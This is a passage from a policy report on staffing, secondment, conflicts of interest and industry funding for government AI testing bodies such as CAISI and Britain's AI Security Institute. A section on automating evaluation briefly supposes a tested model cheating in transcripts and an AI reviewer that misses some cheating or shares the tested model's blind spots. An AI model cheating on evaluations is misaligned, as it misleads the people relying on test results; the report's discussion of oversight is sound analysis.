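| Yearly departures | Hires needed to stay at 22 | Staff with more than three years' service | Chance that a team of five loses two or more in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
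| 8% | 1.8 | 78% | 5% |
| 12% | 2.6 | 68% | 11% |
| 30% | 6.6 | 34% | 47% |

If a post stays empty for six months and the new hire needs another six to become useful, each departure means the loss of a year of work. At 30% turnover, a body with 22 staff would lose between six and seven years of work annually, close to a third of the staff time it budgets for.

The EU's six-year contract limit has a similar effect even if nobody leaves early. In a unit that hires steadily on these contracts, a sixth of the staff must leave each year, and only half will have more than three years' service.

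The model leaves out several factors. New recruits usually leave more often than long-serving staff, so a real agency with 30% turnover may keep more veterans than the formula predicts. Departures also cluster, because a budget cut or an unpopular director affects everyone at once, which makes losing a whole team more likely than the table suggests. CAISI is also too new for its staffing to have settled into a stable pattern. Almost none of its staff could have worked there for three years by late 2026, whatever its turnover rate.

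Long service is not always valuable. Someone who spent 2023 testing chatbots had to relearn much of the job when models began to act as agents.

The FAA's figures for certification engineers provide a test of the model. Ryan's *FAA Calls For More Safety Inspectors, Engineers* reports that the agency hired 60 of them in fiscal 2025, lost 91 and ended with 728, a departure rate of about 12%. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan* (2026) forecasts that over the next decade it will lose an average of 66 a year, or between 8% and 9%, and hire an average of 75. On those figures, its engineering staff would grow to about 810. That growth depends on 2025 having been an unusual year, because if departures stay at 12%, hiring 75 a year would eventually reduce the staff to 625.

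Aircraft manufacturers have noticed the FAA's loss of experience. McMillin, in *GAMA*, reports that the head of the association for makers of small and business aircraft sees "real challenges" in the agency's relatively new workforce. Companies that need the FAA's approval have an interest in its keeping good engineers, an interest that AI developers mostly lack.

The FAA also recruits people later in their careers. Staff in its aviation safety organization are 46 on average when they join, and those in safety-critical jobs retire at 66. Many of them learned the work in industry and came to the agency as a second career. AI evaluation is too new to have many such veterans, and a skilled engineer in their thirties would give up more years of high pay by joining the government. The FAA pays some inspectors a $25,000 recruitment bonus if they agree to stay for three years, and CAISI could offer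 similar bonuses within federal limits.

### What NIST and the AI bodies have lost

NIST's staff shrank by 17% in the year after President Trump took office, according to *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (Zhang, 2026). Only about 80 of the more than 700 people who left used the administration's deferred resignation scheme, which paid employees for several months if they agreed to go. NIST made no formal layoffs in 2025, so most of the losses came through retirements, ordinary resignations and other departures outside the scheme.

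The hiring freeze stopped agencies from replacing the staff they lost. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) shows that the Commerce Department as a whole lost 7,013 people in the first half of 2025, or 15.4% of its workforce, and hired 951. From April to June it hired only 105, in a department of more than 40,000.

NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, whose work overlaps with CAISI's, lost about 89 people in a year and had 289 left, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). If it hired almost nobody during that year, its staff shrank by nearly a quarter. If it now hired 40 people and lost 8% of its staff each year, it would take more than six years to return to its earlier size, and many of the replacements would still be learning the job.

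Fierce Sensors reported that about a dozen of NIST's top cybersecurity officials were leaving, including the chief of its Computer Security Division and the head of the group that validates security products. CAISI could once have asked people like these for help with a difficult cyber test.

Federal employees on probation, typically in their first year or two, are much easier to dismiss, which also makes new agencies vulnerable to cuts. A body founded in 2023 had many such employees in early 2025. That February, Fortune (2025) relayed reports that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff, mostly recent hires. The firings were still threatened in April, when 21 Democratic lawmakers asked the commerce secretary to stop them, according to *Cutting NIST's Workforce Threatens American Tech Innovation and Leadership* (2025), a brief from FDD, a Washington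 think tank. GAO counted 868 dismissals of probationary staff across the Commerce Department in the first half of the year. A court later ruled the government's mass firings of probationary staff illegal, but many of those dismissed did not get their jobs back.

In such a year, the threat of being fired is enough to make an engineer with an offer from a developer leave, and those with the best offers are likely to go first.

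ABC News reports departures from CAISI but gives no number, so nobody outside the government can calculate its turnover. The visible changes are among senior staff. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the center's last permanent director resigned in July 2026 after three months. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that in October the administration was also planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. If CAISI has about 22 people, those three are about one in seven of its staff.

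Britain has a broader and older hiring problem. In March 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that about half of the digital and data posts the civil service advertised in 2024 had gone unfilled. The AI Security Institute seems to have done better, since it listed no open technical posts in November 2026, though it may have run out of money to hire more people rather than filled every post. Stan counted 36 staff in the EU AI Office unit responsible for evaluations. This is the most useful public figure for the office, but it doesn't include vacant posts.

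### What leaves with a person

Much of an evaluator's skill is never written down. Someone who has spent months testing models' hacking ability may know that a certain model stops early unless the surrounding software tells it how much time remains, or that an automatic grader accepts a certain kind of wrong answer. Evaluators publish the test set-up that worked but seldom record the ones that failed, so a successor may try them all again. Meanwhile the tests will underrate the model, and no one can tell from a low score that the tester was inexperienced.

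Test infrastructure is only slightly easier to hand over. A mock company network may consist of dozens of simulated machines, with small repairs that only the person who made them understands. Shared software helps because an engineer who already knows the AI Security Institute's Inspect can start work at another body that uses it without first learning an in-house system.

When an evaluation specialist leaves, their relationships are probably the hardest thing to replace. CAISI's access to models depends partly on whether a company's staff trust the people who ask for it. NIST advertised a single job that combined managing CAISI's partnerships with frontier developers and delivering technical guidelines, so if that person leaves, CAISI has to rebuild both at once. Intelligence officers are even slower than company staff to confide in a stranger, and a replacement needs their own security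 clearance.

Some evaluators leave for the developers whose models they used to test. They know the government's unpublished questions, and even if they honor a confidentiality agreement, they still remember which abilities those questions measure. The public body then has to change its tests, which adds work for the remaining staff. These moves also have some benefit, because a former official inside a company knows what the public testers need and whom to call.

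### Why people join anyway

The AI Security Institute shows that a government can recruit specialists without matching developers' pay. Its 100-plus technical staff come from industry, universities and nonprofit laboratories, according to its *About* page. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI and is also the prime minister's AI adviser.

The work itself is a large part of the institute's appeal, and few jobs in industry offer the same combination of advantages. Staff can compare several companies' models before release, whereas an evaluator at a developer usually sees only that company's unreleased models. They have enough computing power to run serious experiments, and they can publish research and pursue ideas without having to ship a product. Their findings can also reach the prime minister's office.

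These are recruitment claims, so the institute naturally presents them favourably. The size of its technical staff is better evidence, though it doesn't show how much each attraction contributes. The technical allowance also matters, because few engineers would accept £74,605 for work that pays several times as much elsewhere, but many can live well on £145,000. Britain seems to have raised salaries enough that people who care about the work can afford to choose it.

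The mission attracted people in the United States too. Paul Christiano, who had led research at OpenAI on making models behave as intended, joined the American institute in 2024 as head of AI safety. But people who come for the mission may leave when it changes, even if their salary stays the same. CAISI has since stopped publishing its assessments, which removes one of the main rewards for a researcher. It also has much less computing power than a developer or its British counterpart. Higher pay would help CAISI recruit, but it would have done little about the hiring freeze or the threat of dismissal.

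Britain also has to replace staff who leave. Geoffrey Irving was the institute's chief scientist in June 2026, but by November its careers page described Irving as its former chief scientist. The institute has not published a turnover rate. The rate would be worth publishing because it greatly affects how many people the institute must hire: about 30 new technical staff a year at 30% turnover, but only eight at 8%.

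### Whether AI agents can make up the difference

AI agents can now write test software, run it overnight and search the results for anything odd. Some people therefore expect a small team to do work that once required a large one, which would make a shortage of specialists much less serious.

Some evaluation work is already automated. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which one model holds test conversations with another and a third grades them, and the AI Security Institute used an early version in its own testing. Such tools could save the most time in reading transcripts. Suppose a tester has 10,000 transcripts, and the model cheated in 100 of them. An AI reviewer that catches 90% of the cheating and wrongly flags 5% of the honest transcripts would flag 585 in total. At 20 minutes each, a person could check those in about five weeks, compared with nearly two years for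 the full set.

The reviewer in this example would still miss ten cases of cheating, and nobody would know without reading a sample of the transcripts it passed. Someone also has to decide what counts as cheating and whether a question was faulty, and only a person who knows the subject can do this reliably. If the reviewer comes from the same developer as the model being tested, it may share that model's blind spots.

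NIST's experience with encryption suggests how far automation can help a short-staffed agency. Private laboratories test encryption products, and NIST then reviews their reports. Junior staff used to read hundreds of pages for each product. The agency has cut its backlog from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months, and hopes to reduce the whole process to days. But David Hawes, who manages the programme, told an advisory board in January 2026 that this progress had come despite the staff losses. The 30 most recent validations had taken an average of 348 days each. Hawes suggested that further automation could be difficult with the remaining staff, because building the tools also takes staff time.

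Testing encryption products is also easier than evaluating AI, because NIST checks those products against a written standard, while CAISI often has to invent the measurement first. Its assessment team's work includes finding ways to measure partial progress on hard tasks. An AI agent can help with that work but cannot take responsibility for whether the measurement is valid.

A rough calculation suggests that automation alone would not make up for CAISI's shortage of staff. Suppose agents make half of its work five times faster but don't speed up the other half, such as judging results, negotiating access and briefing officials. Each job would then take 60% of the time, so 22 people could do the work of about 37. Even if the automated half took no time, they could do the work of only 44, fewer than the roughly 57 that IFP's limited version of CAISI needs. Agents also help developers to build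 models faster and let those models work for longer on each task, so there will be more to test and longer transcripts to read.

Automation offers some protection against turnover. When a team writes its methods into software, a new hire can run last year's test on the first day, but still needs an experienced colleague to notice when the test has stopped working.

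## Secondees and other borrowed staff

A public body that cannot hire enough specialists can borrow some. A secondee works there for a fixed period while still holding a job with another employer, being paid by it or having a right to return to it. The public body gets someone who already knows the work, but that person's career still depends partly on the other employer.

How much this matters for AI testing depends on who lends the staff. A developer may gain a lot if a rival's model does badly in a test, while a university gains little from a bad result.

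### Universities, research centres and other agencies

The main American route for borrowing staff from outside the federal government dates from 1970. In its guidance *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal staffing, lists the employers that qualify: state, local and tribal governments, universities, federally funded research centres and some nonprofits. Companies do not qualify, but a nonprofit that tests AI models might if a federal agency certified it.

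An assignment can last two years, and the agency can extend it for two more. The person must have held a career post with the home employer for at least 90 days, and the agreement should guarantee the same job or a comparable one afterwards. The agency may pay all, some or none of the cost. GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022) explains that people on these loans can stay on their home employer's payroll at their normal salary, which the agency reimburses. CAISI could use this to bring in people whose salaries exceed the federal pay ceiling, although some agencies set their own limits.

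GAO examined four departments and agencies that it expected to use the staff-borrowing scheme often, including NASA and the Department of Energy. In each year from 2016 to 2020, borrowed staff made up less than 1% of their civilian workforces. Officials said borrowing was quicker than hiring and brought in people they could not otherwise get. One borrowed manager ran AI research at DARPA that led to advances in voice recognition. OPM lacks complete data on the scheme's use across government, and disagreed with GAO's recommendation to collect it.

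Borrowed staff must obey most of the conflict-of-interest laws that bind federal employees. Section 208 of the criminal code bars them from working on a matter that would affect their own finances or their home employer's. They can keep their shares if they recuse themselves from the matter, or they can ask for a written waiver. Section 1905 forbids them to disclose companies' confidential information. Section 207 limits how they can lobby the government after they leave about matters they handled, and Energy Department officials told GAO that such restrictions had led some candidates to decline.

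University staff may still have ties to industry. OPM lets agencies count some consulting income as part of an academic's pay, which could include income from advising a developer. An agency has to ask about such work. In 2017, the National Science Foundation's inspector general found that the foundation needed better controls on conflicts of interest among its borrowed staff.

Federal agencies can also lend employees to one another, which is called a detail. These employees have no outside employer to return to, and the same ethics laws cover them throughout. The borrowing agency normally pays. A 1985 ruling by the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, generally forbids unpaid details between agencies because the borrower would in effect be spending more than Congress gave it. The ruling makes exceptions when the work also serves the lender's own purposes or when the loan costs the lender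 very little. Testing whether a model helps with chemical weapons would arguably serve the Department of Homeland Security too, so CAISI has a reasonable case for borrowing the department's specialists without paying for them.

CAISI has also invited outside experts to be guest researchers, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. CAISI has not published how many people have joined through any of these routes.

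### The US Tech Force

None of these routes lets CAISI borrow an engineer from a developer on ordinary staff-loan terms, but the US Tech Force, which the Trump administration launched in December 2025, could. OPM named OpenAI, Google's public-sector business, Microsoft, Meta and xAI among the first partner companies, and the Commerce Department among the host agencies. Scale AI, which built a chemistry benchmark with CAISI, joined later. Anthropic is not listed among the first partners or the later ones.

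LawAI's *US Tech Force* describes a programme that aims to recruit about 1,000 people a year, most of them early in their careers, for terms of one or two years. Partner companies also nominate experienced managers, who take unpaid leave or resign, and the host agency pays their salary. Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026) reported that OPM wanted more than 100 such managers, but that it was unclear how many recruits would be on leave from a company.

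LawAI points out that Tech Force's listed projects do not include AI evaluation, though such work would fit the programme's aims. OPM has not said whether any recruits work at CAISI. Recruitment has been slower than planned. According to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026), agencies had brought in 10 people by May and about 60 by June. The total reached roughly 500 in November, half the goal for the first group.

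Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* (2025) reported at the launch that managers who take leave from their companies to join do not have to sell their company shares and can return to their old jobs. Some of those shares vest, or become the employee's property, during the leave. Section 209 of the criminal code bans outside pay for government work, so OPM asked whether this vesting was legal. The Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) concluded that it generally was, provided the company had awarded the shares for earlier work and treated other kinds of leave the same way. It advised companies to make any discretionary award before deciding whom to nominate.

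Their example was an employee whose shares vest in equal quarterly instalments over three years and who spends the second year in government. If the award were worth $600,000, the employee would receive $200,000 during the year in government, slightly more than the top of the main federal pay scale, and would have another $200,000 to collect after returning.

Scott Kupor, OPM's director, defends the arrangement in *Pounding the Rock at OPM* (Kupor, 2026). Fewer than 2% of American workers are in the federal workforce, and he argues that making the others give up deferred pay would keep many of them out of government. That is probably right for experienced AI engineers, whose shares can be worth more than their salaries. Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told Nextgov/FCW that advising the government on AI while holding AI shares would have been "a no-go" in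 that White House.

The legal opinion is a poor guide to CAISI. It assumes a large listed company with a varied business, an employee with no policymaking role, and recusal from anything that affects the company. It does not cover start-ups. Under the opinion, a company's dealings with a small agency could also be a problem if they made up a large part of the agency's spending. CAISI spends little on developers, but nearly all its work concerns a few of them. Fortune (2026) reported that Kupor promised further safeguards, including keeping these recruits away from procurement decisions, but that restriction would not cover safety tests.

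### Secondment in Britain and the EU

The AI Security Institute mentions secondment in its job advertisements as another way to join, with different benefits from direct employment. Its website doesn't give the number of secondees. In Britain the department and the home employer normally agree the terms, including who pays, and civil service recruitment rules generally allow secondments of up to two years without an open competition. Those rules don't exclude employees of AI developers.

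Secondees to the British civil service have to declare shareholdings and other interests that their work could affect. Managers then decide whether the person must sell the shares or stay away from certain work. This leaves more to managers' judgement than section 208, which makes it a crime to take part in work that affects one's own financial interests. The Official Secrets Act covers some of what secondees learn, and the secondment agreement usually adds a duty of confidentiality. Britain sometimes imposes waiting periods on departing officials, but these give little protection here because secondees are supposed to return to their employer.

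The European Commission borrows "seconded national experts", mainly from member states' public administrations. Under its 2008 rules, independent universities and nonprofit research bodies can lend people in exceptional cases, but commercial developers cannot. The home employer keeps paying the expert's salary, and the Commission adds an allowance. A secondment initially lasts up to two years and can be extended to four, or to six in exceptional cases. Experts may not take instructions from their home employer. They must report conflicts of interest, including financial ones, and keep what they learn confidential after they leave.

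These rules exclude the most obvious commercial conflicts of interest, but a government may also favour a particular developer. A French official on loan to the EU AI Office might hesitate before reporting a serious fault in a model from Mistral, France's leading developer. A count of national experts in the unit that evaluates models is not readily available.

| Route | Open to a developer's employee? | Who pays | Usual limit |
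|---|---|---|---|
| US assignment under the 1970 act | No | Negotiated | 2 years, plus 2 |
| US detail between agencies | No | Usually the borrowing agency | Set by agreement |
| US Tech Force | Yes | Host agency | 1 to 2 years |
| UK secondment | Yes | Negotiated | 2 years |
| EU national expert | No | Home employer, plus an EU allowance | 4 years, exceptionally 6 |

### What borrowing adds and what it risks

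An engineer seconded from a developer arrives with up-to-date knowledge of how to get the best out of a model, which CAISI's own staff might need weeks to work out. The secondee can also teach permanent staff, who keep that knowledge after the secondee leaves.

The time savings are less certain. LawAI puts ordinary federal hiring at about 100 days and security clearance at two to six months or more. An engineer on a one-year term who waits six months for clearance has only half the term left for classified work. When the term ends, the agency has to start again. If seven of CAISI's roughly 22 staff were secondees on two-year terms, it would have to replace three or four of them every year, on top of ordinary departures. OPM tells agencies not to offer permanent jobs to people they borrow under the 1970 act, so even a secondee who wants to stay usually has to leave.

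Many people in government AI testing, including leaders of the AI Security Institute, once worked for developers, but their incentives differ from those of staff on loan. Former employees who have sold their shares no longer profit when their old company does well. They may hope to work for a developer again, and so might want to please several of them. A secondee already has a job to return to, and so has more reason to protect that employer and less reason to please other companies.

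Secondees can be biased without intending to be. They may give up early when looking for flaws in their home company's model, or spend an extra week attacking a rival's. Boeing's engineers checked their own employer's aircraft for the FAA. Recusing secondees from testing their home company's models prevents the equivalent in AI testing, but it does much less to stop them from being harder on competitors.

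Secondees may also bring their industry's view of what counts as a risk. Developers have put much work into tests for hacking and biological weapons. An engineer trained on those tests might consider other risks, such as a model's influence on users' opinions, outside the scope of evaluation. Recusal doesn't help, because this assumption affects the choice of tests for every company. A public body can limit the effect by having permanent staff decide which risks to evaluate and asking secondees only how to test for them.

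Leaks would do the most damage to CAISI and the AI Security Institute, because both depend on developers to share models voluntarily. A developer can stop sharing if it even suspects that a rival's employee is reading its test results.

### What studies of the revolving door found

Economists have studied people who move between regulators and industry, though not AI testers or current secondees. Their results are mixed.

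Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used online CVs to follow about 35,000 current and former American banking regulators. More of them left for private jobs during booms. Both arrivals and departures rose when and where enforcement was stricter. If regulators were trading leniency for jobs, departures should have risen when enforcement was weak. The researchers suggest that regulators instead gain from strict and complicated rules, because companies will pay more for people who understand them. Highly educated staff left sooner, and time spent in regulatory jobs was getting shorter.

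*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. It measured how much of investors' losses the SEC recovered, whether criminal charges followed, and whether the SEC sued the chief executive. On average, lawyers who later joined firms that defend companies against the SEC had got tougher results than their colleagues, though there was some evidence of leniency among those based in Washington.

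*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found the opposite among American patent examiners. Examiners approved applications from firms that later hired them at a rate about 10 percentage points higher than other firms' applications, from a base of roughly two-thirds. They were also more lenient towards other firms that might have hired them, especially in years when those firms were recruiting. The resulting patents received fewer citations, which suggests they were worse.

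The difference probably comes from what employers could see and what they wanted from a hire. An SEC lawyer who wins a hard case in court demonstrates the skill that a defence firm needs. A patent examiner decides alone, in a process that few outsiders follow, and a firm benefits directly from each approval. The studies also measured different things. The banking study tracked flows of staff across whole states, which could hide favours by individuals. The SEC study covered only litigated cases, so it would miss a lawyer who helped a company by dropping a case early. The patent study offers the strongest evidence of favours by individuals, because examiners in the same technical field handle similar applications and have little choice over which ones they get.

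Like patent examiners, CAISI's testers now work mostly out of public view and have a lot of discretion, in their case over how hard to push a model. Like SEC lawyers, they can also impress a future employer by being tough, since a developer that receives a report of a serious flaw knows who found it, and developers compete to hire people with that skill. A government could encourage tough testing by publishing more results with the testers' names. It could also have a second person repeat some tests, which is much easier for software than for a patent decision.

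The banking findings are harder to apply to AI testing because there are so few developers. A bank examiner who annoys one bank can seek work at thousands of others, but if only five developers do the most advanced work, a tester who offends one loses the chance at a fifth of the best-paid jobs in the field. This may push testers towards leniency more strongly than anything in the banking data. The banking study's finding about booms probably applies to AI too, because developers are hiring heavily and public bodies struggle to keep staff.

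### Testing a rival's unreleased model

Suppose an engineer takes a year's leave from one developer, Company A, to work for a government testing body. The engineer still has $400,000 of unvested shares in A. A rival, Company B, submits an unreleased model, and the engineer knows more than anyone else on the team about testing models for hacking ability. This could easily happen at CAISI. In May 2026, it agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. All three companies belong to corporate groups that are Tech Force partners.

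CAISI could not borrow this engineer from A under the 1970 act, but it could through the Tech Force, and the engineer could keep the shares. Section 208 would then bar the engineer from working on any test with a "direct and predictable" effect on A's finances. A narrow reading covers only tests of A's own models. A wider reading also covers tests of B's models, because a bad result that delayed B's release could send B's customers to A. If A's shares then rose by 5%, the engineer would gain $20,000. The FDA already asks outside experts who review a drug about their holdings in competing companies. The wider reading seems right in an industry this small, but CAISI's managers could be tempted to grant a waiver when nobody else had the skill to do the test.

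In Britain, the engineer would declare the job at A and the shares, and managers at the AI Security Institute would decide whether to allow the test. The EU AI Office could not take the engineer as a national expert. The engineer could resign from A and apply for a job at the Office, but would still have to stay out of any matter in which a personal interest, such as shares in A, could affect their independence.

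Selling the shares would remove the $20,000 incentive, but the engineer could still learn B's secrets. If the transcripts showed that B's model recovers from failed attacks by keeping a particular kind of record, the engineer could suggest the same method after returning to A, without copying any files. Section 1905 makes disclosure a crime, but B would find it very hard to prove where the idea came from, and the engineer might not remember.

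The most important safeguard is therefore to keep the engineer away from rivals' unreleased models, and from the transcripts, results and meetings about them. Written confidentiality agreements and share sales help but can't replace this. A could also agree to keep the engineer off related projects for six months after the leave, by which time much of the information would be out of date. But fewer engineers would then volunteer, and it would be hard to check whether A complied.

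Such a rule would exclude a secondee from some of the most valuable work at CAISI. If five developers submitted models, recusal from A's alone would still leave four to test. But under the broader rule the engineer could still improve general testing software, train colleagues and test models that anyone can download, including most of the leading Chinese ones. A has a commercial interest in those results too, but outsiders with enough computing power can repeat the tests. For B's model, CAISI would do better to borrow someone with no ties to a developer from a university or a federally funded research centre, even if that person needed longer to draw out the model's best performance.

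## Industry fees and private auditors as substitutes for public money

Borrowed staff can fill gaps for a year or two, but they don't give an agency lasting funding. If Congress provides too little money, an agency can charge the industry it oversees, or the government can have companies pay private auditors to do some of the work. The FDA has charged drug companies fees since 1992, long enough for researchers to measure the effects. Private audits of AI developers are just starting.

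### How drug review fees work

By the late 1980s, drug companies often waited more than two years for the FDA to decide on a new drug, largely because the agency had too few reviewers. They had long opposed fees, fearing that Congress would cut the agency's budget by the same amount. They changed their minds when the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 offered faster decisions and protected the existing budget.

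A drug company pays the FDA once when it applies for approval, and then every year for each approved product it sells. A full application cost $100,000 in the first year of the fees. In fiscal 2026 it cost about $4.7 million, and the yearly fee was about $442,000 per product. The application fee is the same whether the FDA approves the drug or turns it down.

In return, the FDA accepts deadlines. It agreed that by 1997 it would review 90% of standard applications within 12 months, and 90% of applications for drugs that offered a major advance within six months. It can meet a deadline without approving the drug, by telling the company what is wrong with the application.

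The fees expire every five years unless Congress renews them. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates the fees and deadlines with industry representatives, consults patient groups separately, and sends the package to Congress. The current fees expire at the end of September 2027. If they lapsed, the FDA would lose the money for much of its review staff, so lawmakers have a strong reason to accept the agreement between the agency and the companies.

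Congress also wrote a rule to stop the fees from replacing public money. The FDA may collect the fees only if its ordinary appropriation stays at or above a baseline that rises with inflation. It must also spend a minimum amount of that appropriation on drug review.

The fees worked as the companies had hoped. GAO reported in 2002 that the FDA's drug review staff had grown from about 1,300 in 1992 to about 2,300 in 2001. The median time to approve a standard drug fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008) that earlier access to drugs had saved at least 140,000 years of life, compared with at most 56,000 lost to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons.

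The rule protecting public money required the FDA to keep up its spending on drug review even when its appropriation did not cover federal pay rises. Officials told GAO that they had cut staff in other programmes to make up the difference. A fee can therefore weaken the parts of an agency that it doesn't pay for.

### Deadlines and drug safety

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) examined whether the FDA's review deadlines had made reviewers hurry. Approvals bunched in the weeks before a deadline. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. Withdrawals are rare, so the withdrawal estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.3 to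 27.8).

FDA officials replied in the same journal that the researchers had made errors in their data, and that the link with safety problems disappeared when the agency's own records were used. Carpenter's team corrected the data and defended its main conclusion. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, a 2012 study by Carpenter and other co-authors, also counted safety alerts and again found more problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

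The evidence that approvals bunch up before deadlines is stronger than the evidence that this makes drugs less safe. Reviewers may leave their hardest decisions until last, in which case the drugs approved just before a deadline would have had more safety problems anyway. GAO also found little change in the overall share of new drugs that companies withdrew for safety reasons, which was 3.1% before the act and 3.5% after it. The fees probably did more good than harm, but reviewers can still end a review too early because of a deadline.

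Executive Order 14409 envisages no more than 30 days of early access, so AI testers already have a deadline. The FDA received enough money with its deadlines to hire about 1,000 more people, but CAISI received no comparable funding with its own.

### Whether AI developers could pay a similar fee

Illinois has already created a small AI fee. A law signed in July 2026 lets a state agency bill large frontier developers pro rata for the cost of administering it (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law counts a developer as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

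The companies can easily afford to pay for CAISI as well. If six developers split the $84 million a year that IFP estimates a full CAISI would cost, each would pay $14 million. That is less than 3% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that Illinois counts as large, and most leading developers earn many times what that company does.

Having so few payers also makes fee revenue less stable. The FDA collects its yearly fee on more than 2,500 products, so its revenue would barely change if one company stopped paying. If one of six AI developers merged with another or gave up frontier work, a flat fee would bring in $14 million less, enough to pay for about 31 CAISI staff. The Illinois method avoids this loss because the agency works out its costs first and then divides them, so the remaining five developers would pay $16.8 million each.

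Industry influence over fee negotiations is harder to fix. Every five years the FDA negotiates fees with trade associations that represent many companies with competing interests. CAISI would face about six companies, all of which would want fewer and shorter tests. Congress could reduce their influence by setting the fees through a formula, such as a share of revenue, and by keeping the choice of tests out of the negotiations.

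Drug companies also get something valuable for their money, because they can't sell a drug until the FDA approves it. CAISI has no approval to offer AI developers, so Congress would have to make payment compulsory.

The rule that protects the FDA's appropriation would do little for CAISI if Congress copied it directly. With a baseline of $10 million, fees would have to supply the other $74 million, or 88% of the total. If the fees lapsed, CAISI would be left with only the $10 million. A better baseline would be about $26 million, IFP's estimate for the limited version, so that basic testing could continue without the developers' money.

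A fee wouldn't make CAISI independent of Congress either. Congress still has to permit the FDA to collect and spend its fees in each year's appropriations act. During the 2018–19 shutdown, the agency could keep reviewing drugs with fees left over from earlier years, but couldn't accept new applications that required a payment. Congress can also refuse to create a fee, as it did with the proposed fee for food plants.

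### Gifts through a NIST Foundation

The EPIC Act, a bill introduced in two successive Congresses, would let companies and philanthropies support NIST voluntarily through a nonprofit NIST Foundation. IFP expects the foundation could pay for fellowships and large partnerships with industry, which NIST finds hard to run itself. CAISI would still need appropriations for its core work. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

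The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, has had such a foundation since the 1990s. In 2018 the NIH stopped a $100 million trial of moderate drinking. Alcohol companies had agreed to pay about two-thirds of the cost through the foundation. An internal review found that staff had sought the industry's money and that, despite the foundation's role, early contacts with companies appeared to have influenced the trial's design.

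A NIST Foundation could fund fellowships for university researchers with little risk of donor influence. It would be a poor way to pay for tests of a donor's own models, or even for research that requires CAISI to choose between studying hacking and studying how a model influences its users, because developers may care a lot about that choice.

### The Illinois audit law

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor once a year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California and New York, the other two states with frontier AI laws, have no such requirement.

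Under the Illinois act, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety, and the act provides for conflict-of-interest screening. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. No other 2026 scheme guarantees that the public can see the auditor's findings.

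The audit covers whether the developer has complied with the act and whether its internal compliance controls work. The auditor does not have to measure how much a model would help someone make a weapon. The act requires a developer to write its own plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, so a developer with lenient thresholds could follow its plan exactly and get a good report.

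A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, so bad publicity may deter developers more than the fine does.

A small provision in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* should help testers. The act does not count sharing a model mainly for evaluation as deployment, so a developer can give an evaluator early access without first publishing the report required at deployment.

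### The auditors in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on models, a company team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves.

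The accord initially set no deadlines, but on 3 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

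The order of these deadlines is odd, because each company is to hire its auditor a month before it must settle the standards the auditor will apply. An auditor could help write the standards, but would then be checking its own work. The companies choose and pay the auditors, and the reports go to the companies' own boards. No reports from any of the four layers go to CAISI or the public.

Still, an outside evaluator with access to a company's systems may find faults that its staff missed, and a board that receives a bad report in writing will find it harder to claim ignorance. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord "a start". That description seems fair, because the accord is a promise that carries no penalty if broken.

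### Licensed auditors and a clearinghouse

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan's wider AI bill, the draft Great American AI Act, would require every large developer to hire a private "independent verification organization" licensed by CAISI. These auditors would check whether the developer follows its safety plan and whether the plan reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which is a harder question than the one in Illinois. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), they would report to CAISI's director twice a year and whenever the director asked for an extra audit.

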